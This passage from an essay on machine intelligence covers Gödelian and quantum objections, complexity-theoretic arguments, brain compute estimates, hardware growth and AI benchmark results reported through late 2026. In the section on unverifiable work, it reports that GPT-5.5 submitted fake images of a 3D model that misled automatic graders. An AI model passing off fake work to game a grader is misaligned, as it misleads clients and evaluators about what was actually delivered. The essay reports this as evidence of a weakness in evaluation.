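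Machines' success at finding computer-checkable proofs does not settle Penrose's formal claim. Any proof a computer can check lies within some formal system, so finding one never requires a machine to go beyond all such systems. No finite number of successes could show that one program matches everything people could ever establish. But the formal claim also does not rule out a machine proving any particular theorem that people can prove, since for each theorem with a proof, some program finds it.

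### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum proposal

Penrose believes that computers can simulate all the physics now known, so if human thought is noncomputable, the brain must use some process that physicists have yet to describe. He looks for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, until it "collapses" into one of them. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse after a time of roughly τ = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between two superposed arrangements of matter. Larger differences lead to faster collapse. He also supposed that no computer could calculate the outcome.

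Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. He and Penrose published a theory called orchestrated objective reduction in 1996. In the theory, the proteins in many neurons' microtubules enter a superposition together, which collapses after about 25 milliseconds. Each collapse is a moment of consciousness and affects how the neurons fire.

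The proposal depends on the noncomputable collapse. An ordinary quantum computer would not suffice, because a conventional computer could solve any problem it can, given enough time. Evidence of quantum effects in neurons would therefore not show that the brain can do something computers can't.

The main physical objection is that superpositions are fragile, especially in a warm, wet environment like the brain. Collisions and electrical forces from surrounding molecules destroy them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) how long superpositions in the brain could last. Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, and recalculated the time for microtubules.

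| Process | Approximate time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a neuron that is both firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Neural activity relevant to thought | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

By Tegmark's figures, a superposition in a microtubule disappears at least ten billion times too soon to matter. By the revised figures, it would still have to last at least 250 times longer to survive for 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and his colleagues suggested ways cells might protect it, such as layers of ordered water around the microtubules.

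Chalmers observes that without the Gödelian argument there is little reason to believe in noncomputable physics in the brain. Penrose and Hameroff have not identified a practical task that people can do using such physics but computers cannot, so their theory makes no separate prediction about where AI will fail.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

A machine might be possible in principle and still take too long to build. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation, but argue that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by having a machine learn from data about people. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours,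 and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might display in situation s.

Ingenia's problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a given limit K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

For a situation drawn at random from D, the algorithm must be slightly more likely than random guessing to do something a human might do. Both δ and ε may be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ, for some fixed d, as n grows.

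The engineer's samples are unbiased and free of errors, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented. She needs only a modest chance of doing modestly better than guessing, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. According to the "Ingenia Theorem", her problem is intractable even on these generous terms. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast general solution would also provide fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

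The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given size always predicts y from x, or no program of that size is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The problem is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve it:

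1. Give the method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. Run the method several times and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
3. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

Since no fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance exists, they conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists either.

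Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that may look impressive but will be wrong in exponentially many situations and fail to match human behaviour even approximately. They argue that building separate abilities and combining them would not help, because a fast way to do that would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the mistake in what is effectively step 1. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on other distributions, because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. So the proof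 shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution, and researchers have known for decades that some functions cannot be learned efficiently.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that machines can already do. It would apply equally to pictures and labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so learning to label them would be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. By the same reasoning, learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a mid-grey would also be intractable. The theorem's generous terms do not fix this problem, because an arbitrary distribution may be much harder to learn than the human one.

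To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, show that learning it is hard, and deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner quicker to find some patterns than others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suited natural images. Someone might look for human behaviour that no machine could learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret key, but Guerzhoy doubts that failing to predict these would be very interesting. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

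Children learn to behave like other people from a few years of experience, using brains whose biases evolution supplied. This gives some reason to think that a machine with suitable biases could do the same. But evolution took a very long time to find those biases, so the example doesn't show that engineers will find good ones quickly.

The prediction about existing systems has done badly. A reply of about 125 characters takes 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. Even if 2⁵⁰⁰ of them were acceptable answers to a question, random guessing would succeed only once in 2⁵⁰⁰ attempts. A language model that gives a sensible answer one time in a hundred is vastly better than chance. It is therefore hard to maintain that these systems fail to match human behaviour even approximately. No finite set of successes contradicts the theorem itself, however, because the formal definition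 concerns what happens as situations grow without limit.

Van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests can expose differences between AI systems and people, but an intelligence explosion does not require machines to imitate people. A system that finds proofs or writes programs differently from people is just as useful, and it can learn both from human examples and from whether its results work.

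### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make a broader argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). They maintain that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system, and they argue that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer.

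They use "complex system" to mean one whose many parts, and the ways those parts interact, keep changing, so its past behaviour is not a representative sample of what it will do next. In a conversation, for example, each remark can change what the next one means. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

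Simon (2023), reviewing the first edition, identifies the claim about modelling complex systems as the one on which the argument depends. That claim leads to the predictions that machines will never master human language or social life, and that trying to upload minds into computers is a waste of time.

Landgrebe and Smith plausibly claim that nobody can write equations that predict a brain or a conversation exactly. To show that machines cannot be as capable as people, they must also show that approximate models will always be inadequate. Weather forecasts are useful even though nobody can predict the atmosphere exactly, and people hold conversations without any mathematical model of the person they are talking to. Landgrebe and Smith can point out that a neural network learns from past data and may fail when circumstances change. This is a real weakness, but people also do worse in unfamiliar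 circumstances, and the mathematics does not establish how much a machine's performance must drop.

The prediction about language looks wrong in any ordinary sense of "master". Language models hold long conversations on almost any subject and follow changes of topic and tone. Landgrebe and Smith extend their arguments to ChatGPT in the 2025 edition, so they do not consider such systems exceptions. They could argue that mastery requires everything a competent human speaker can do, including maintaining relationships for many years. Their prediction about social life is harder to test for the same reason. Even if that prediction is right, a machine could be socially inept and still do excellent AI research.

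### Finding new uses for things

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology that all organisms discover affordances, which are opportunities for action in their surroundings, and that algorithms cannot. One of Kauffman's favourite examples is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, when tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, and no rule derives the next use from the earlier ones.

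*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* quotes a passage from another paper in which Kauffman and Roli argue that evolution also finds new uses, which they call affordances, through heritable variation and natural selection. In their view, an algorithm can only search a space of possibilities that its programmers have already defined. Organisms are different because they have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals of their own and makes some features of the world matter to them.

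*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which Jaeger also worked on, makes a related argument. Before an organism can apply any rule, it must decide what is relevant, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. The paper attributes this ability to all living things, including bacteria, and concludes that no algorithm can fully capture it.

The lack of a complete list of a screwdriver's uses is not enough to show that machines are limited, because people have no such list either. A program needs only a way to find uses one at a time, and a short program can produce an unlimited variety of results.

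Algorithms have also found unexpected uses for objects. In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors on a circuit board, hoping to produce a regular oscillation. One of the resulting circuits instead used the board's printed tracks as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had set the goal but had never specified that a track could be an aerial. The algorithm found this use because they tested each circuit in the physical world. A program confined to a simulation without radio waves would have missed it, so this case suggests that contact with the world matters more than being alive.

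Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini tested chatbots more directly in *Best Humans Still Outperform Artificial Intelligence in a Creative Divergent Thinking Task* (2023). They asked people and chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, although the best human answers matched or beat them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that the chatbots had learned from texts in which people describe such uses, and that naming a use is easier than noticing one when it is needed.

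A narrower version of their prediction is that machines will not decide for themselves which problems are worth solving. This might be true of systems with no needs of their own, but it would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion, because people could supply the overall goal of building a more capable system. The machines would still have to choose which smaller problems to work on along the way, and how well they can do that is an empirical question.

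## Do computers match the brain's processing power?

Even if machines can think in principle, they still need enough processing power. At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected the gap was a factor of ten billion, and Vinge thought that if they were right, there might never be a Singularity. The computers of 2026 are a good test of both guesses.

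### Counting what the brain does

Engineers usually measure processing power in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. The brain doesn't work this way, so researchers estimate its power as the number of operations per second a computer would need to do the same tasks.

The most common method is to count signals at synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes the calculation roughly as follows:

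1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Many earlier estimates assumed a rate near 100, but firing takes energy, and by one calculation an average of 1.8 would use more than the whole brain consumes.
3. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses each second.
4. Each signal costs between 1 and 100 operations. One is enough if the signal simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure allows for effects that rise and fade over time.

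The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds it plausible that this range also covers learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires, though some of the experts he consulted were more doubtful. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate how much would be enough, and a better design might need far less. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many would be enough for a new one.

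In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec instead started with the retina, a part of the brain whose job computers could already do. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole. This assumes that the retina does nothing more complicated and that the rest of the brain is similar. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight for these reasons, but the similarity of the answers from two quite different methods is mildly reassuring.

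The computing power needed could be much higher if a simulation has to include more biology. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a simple model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows individual molecules. Most of the disagreement is about how much detail a simulation can leave out.

### How much can one neuron compute?

The best evidence for the pessimists' view of single neurons comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, which forms the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They fed random signals to a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond.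 Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses whose effect on a neuron depends on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce the neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to reproduce with such networks than rat neurons are.

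According to Carlsmith, the seven-layer network in an early version of the study by Beniaguev and his colleagues needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the brain. But Beniaguev and his colleagues thought a smaller network would probably be enough. Their network also predicts every spike, while in many parts of the brain only the firing rate may matter.

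A more basic objection is that something can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of this size can. Success would be very strong evidence for their view. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that this would work. Until someone succeeds, 2 × 10²¹ is better treated as a cautious upper estimate than as a likely one.

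### From 1992 to 2026

The fastest computer of 1992, an NEC SX-3/44 at a Canadian government weather service, performed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the brain was between three and ten orders of magnitude more powerful, it was equivalent to between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the capacity of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is 11 times even the pessimists' figure for the brain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described the data centre as the world's largest in November 2026.

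| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations per second | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|
| Three orders above the 1992 machine | 2 × 10¹³ | 110 million |
| Moravec's retina comparison | 10¹⁴ | 22 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 2.2 million |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | 22,000 |
| Ten orders above the 1992 machine | 2 × 10²⁰ | 11 |
| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 |

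Some of this advantage comes from less precise arithmetic. The 1992 figure is for operations on 64-bit numbers, but Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, which take much less work. For example, heise online's *Zettascale10* describes a planned Oracle cluster advertised at 1.6 × 10²² operations per second at 4 bits, which would reach only 3.2 × 10¹⁹ at 64 bits. The fastest computer of 2026 on the standard 64-bit test, China's LineShine, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸. That is eight orders of magnitude above the 1992 machine, so by this measure computers are still two orders of magnitude short of the pessimists' figure.

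8 bits is probably the fairer choice for comparisons with the brain. Synapses are noisy, and most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the information stored in each at about five bits or less. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. But Epoch AI's figure is a theoretical maximum, and real programs use only part of it. Epoch AI also cautions that a company may not run a whole data centre as one training cluster, and three companies use Colossus 2.

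Memory is a more serious complication. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program regenerated the connections at every step. Modern data centres have enough storage, but moving the data is slow. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that a chip's memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which data can travel between its memory and its arithmetic units.

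Each chip in Colossus 2 can move about 8 trillion bytes a second and do roughly 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. AI programs keep such chips busy by using each number many times, but a simulated synapse might use its stored strength only once per signal. The site's roughly 440,000 chips could then handle about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ signals a second, which is still thousands of times Carlsmith's highest count for a brain but far below 2 × 10²⁰. The brain largely avoids this problem because it stores memories in the same synapses that process signals.

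### Energy and Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure forces a device that could have been in either of two states into one of them. This lowers the device's entropy, so the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is:

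1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain, running on 20 watts, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary arithmetic operation erases at least one bit and usually many more. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. For example, a computer might need many operations to imitate a process that erases very little.

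Neurons probably use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much. If that were true of the whole brain, its energy would be enough for roughly 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ elementary steps a second, close to the range Carlsmith reached by counting synapses.

Data centres are also far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. The computing equipment in Colossus 2 draws 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million brains. Each 8-bit operation takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 100 million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. Nobody knows how much of that gap engineers can close.

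How energy-efficient computers are compared with the brain depends on the estimate of the brain's processing power. At Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 uses about 430 watts for each brain it could match, some 20 times what a brain uses. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would use 43 kilowatts. Both are far less than the half gigawatt that Thagard cited for simulating a brain neuron by neuron on 2020 computers.

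### Did hardware growth level off?

Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if no Singularity was coming. The speed of individual processors did begin to level off around then, but not for the reason he gave.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k. The current also falls by a factor of k, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. It also takes up 1/k² as much space, so a chip packed with the smaller transistors gets no hotter, even though they switch k times as fast. For three decades this "Dennard scaling" made chips faster almost automatically. It broke down around 2005 because transistors leak current at very low voltages, even when they are off. Engineers could no longer keep reducing the voltage, and faster chips would have overheated.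 Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles per second since.

Transistors continued to shrink, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to do more work in parallel. They put several processors on each chip, and thousands of simple arithmetic units on graphics chips. Graphics chips turned out to suit neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, because separate units can work on different parts of a grid at the same time.

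Growth in the performance of conventional supercomputers has slowed. The record for 64-bit performance grew about 1.9 times a year from 1993 to 2013, but only about 1.4 times a year from 2013 to 2026. Computing for AI has grown much faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Allowing for errors in the data gives a range of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

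Much of this growth comes from buying more chips. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, with data up to 2025, attributes it equally to the number of chips in each leading cluster and the performance of each chip, which both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion, while Moravec put the price of the most powerful supercomputers of 1998 at tens of millions of dollars. Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three of the eleven orders of magnitude gained since 1992, and less precise arithmetic for perhaps two more. The levelling-off that Vinge described has not happened, but growth now depends much more on how much companies are willing to spend.

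### Why processing power is not enough

Moravec believed that computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive. In a written exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if so, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up progress.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. By his estimate of that power, he was right. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the largest supercomputers had passed that speed by 2005. None of these machines could do everything a person can. Moravec's estimate may have been too low, but the machines also lacked the right programs.

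The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how hard it can be to get the right program even by copying a nervous system. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Simulating so few cells takes little computing power. But as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to the signals it receives.

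Machine learning can produce a program without requiring an understanding of the brain, by using computation to search for one that works. The search takes far more computation than running the result. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Vinge expected something like this in 1993. He thought that writing the software would involve many false starts and experiments, so intelligent machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

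If the human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. Colossus 2 could do that many in under eight minutes at full speed. But a machine without the biases that evolution gave children might need far more computation to learn the same things. We cannot tell from hardware figures alone how good a machine's learning method is, or how long people will take to find a better one.

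## How far has machine intelligence come?

The work AI systems can do is the best evidence of how capable they are. Vinge was forecasting what Chalmers calls AI+, minds more intelligent than any human's. By late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that no human mathematician had managed to solve, but they were still worse than a competent employee at some ordinary office work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

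The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, and it is zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

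On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

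1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid, according to several independently written proof checkers.

Alpöge chose the problem and the general strategy. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

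The project also drew on another company's AI. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Anthropic had reported as recently as August that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt had improved a related bound.

Few people expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted one around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

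Mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true, because its proof has passed every check, but they cannot yet explain why it is true. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the original proof with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed every check.

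### The Unique Games Conjecture

Alpöge's role leaves some doubt about how much Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's results of 6 October are better evidence of what AI can do with little human guidance. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even approximate answers are hard to find. In Max Cut, for example, the aim is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

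The proof has a Lean certificate and was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released that day. OpenAI said most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Humans posed the problems and wrote the earlier papers that the proofs drew on, but they seem to have contributed little to the search for most of these proofs.

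Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, read the paper that night. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and important claims scattered throughout. But she found that the proof introduced a completely new kind of code, the mathematical object central to such arguments, which she called "some alien craziness". Another result in the release, on building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

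OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how rumours of the Unique Games proof led three computer scientists to rush to publish a milestone result of their own before OpenAI announced the proof.

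Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs show how hard it is to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

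A list of solved problems can exaggerate a system's ability, because AI might succeed only on the famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that this doubt doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. But I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at all intellectual activities, and mathematics is only one.

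### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do freelance work that people have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

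An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects judged acceptable.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
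| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By July the agents also worked in pairs. One did the project, and the other inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

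A sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is very fast, but the best agent still fails on most of the projects. To succeed, it only has to satisfy the client, not match the best freelancer in the world.

### Medical diagnosis

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

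In practice, a generalist would refer many of the patients in the hard cases to a specialist. Comparing the system with generalists therefore does not show that it is better than the best available doctor. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because they are more typical, and the system still led by 33 percentage points, according to Microsoft AI. But a simulated case leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and noticing what nobody has written down.

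### How long a task can AI agents complete?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes, and this figure had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 METR's estimate for the best model had passed ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of the test tasks were that long.

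An agent with a time horizon of ten hours would fail on half of all tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for a working day. In METR's 2025 study, the horizon for an 80% success rate was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%.

Time horizons also depend on the type of work. The Center for AI Safety found that a project's length is a poor predictor of its difficulty for agents on the Remote Labor Index, although length predicts difficulty well in programming. In an especially favourable case, Anthropic reports that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to do the same, with funding for five years.

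### Work that nobody can check automatically

The strongest current argument for scepticism is that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

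There is good reason to expect such a gap. If a computer can check the answers, developers can have a model attempt a problem many thousands of times and train it on the attempts that succeed, and users can discard the failures. Neither is easy when the task is to plan a research project, because someone has to read and judge each plan.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could grade work on the Remote Labor Index. It calibrated automatic graders on older models and then applied them to newer ones. The graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Training an agent against such a grader might teach it to produce work that merely looks good.

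Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

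But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which is also open-ended, have risen sharply. The gap between mathematics and open-ended work may be growing only because mathematics has advanced even faster. If so, the gap is evidence that machines will take longer to become good at open-ended work, not that they can't.

### Errors, unfamiliar problems and learning on the job

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that language models are unreliable by design because they produce an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of being wrong, and the model cannot recover from a mistake, the chance that an answer of n pieces is entirely correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 pieces and 0.004% for 1,000.

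By this reasoning, a correct proof of 17 million lines should be practically impossible. The calculation fails because models can recover from mistakes, especially when a program such as Lean finds them. LeCun's argument is still a reasonable warning about long tasks in which nobody notices an error until much later.

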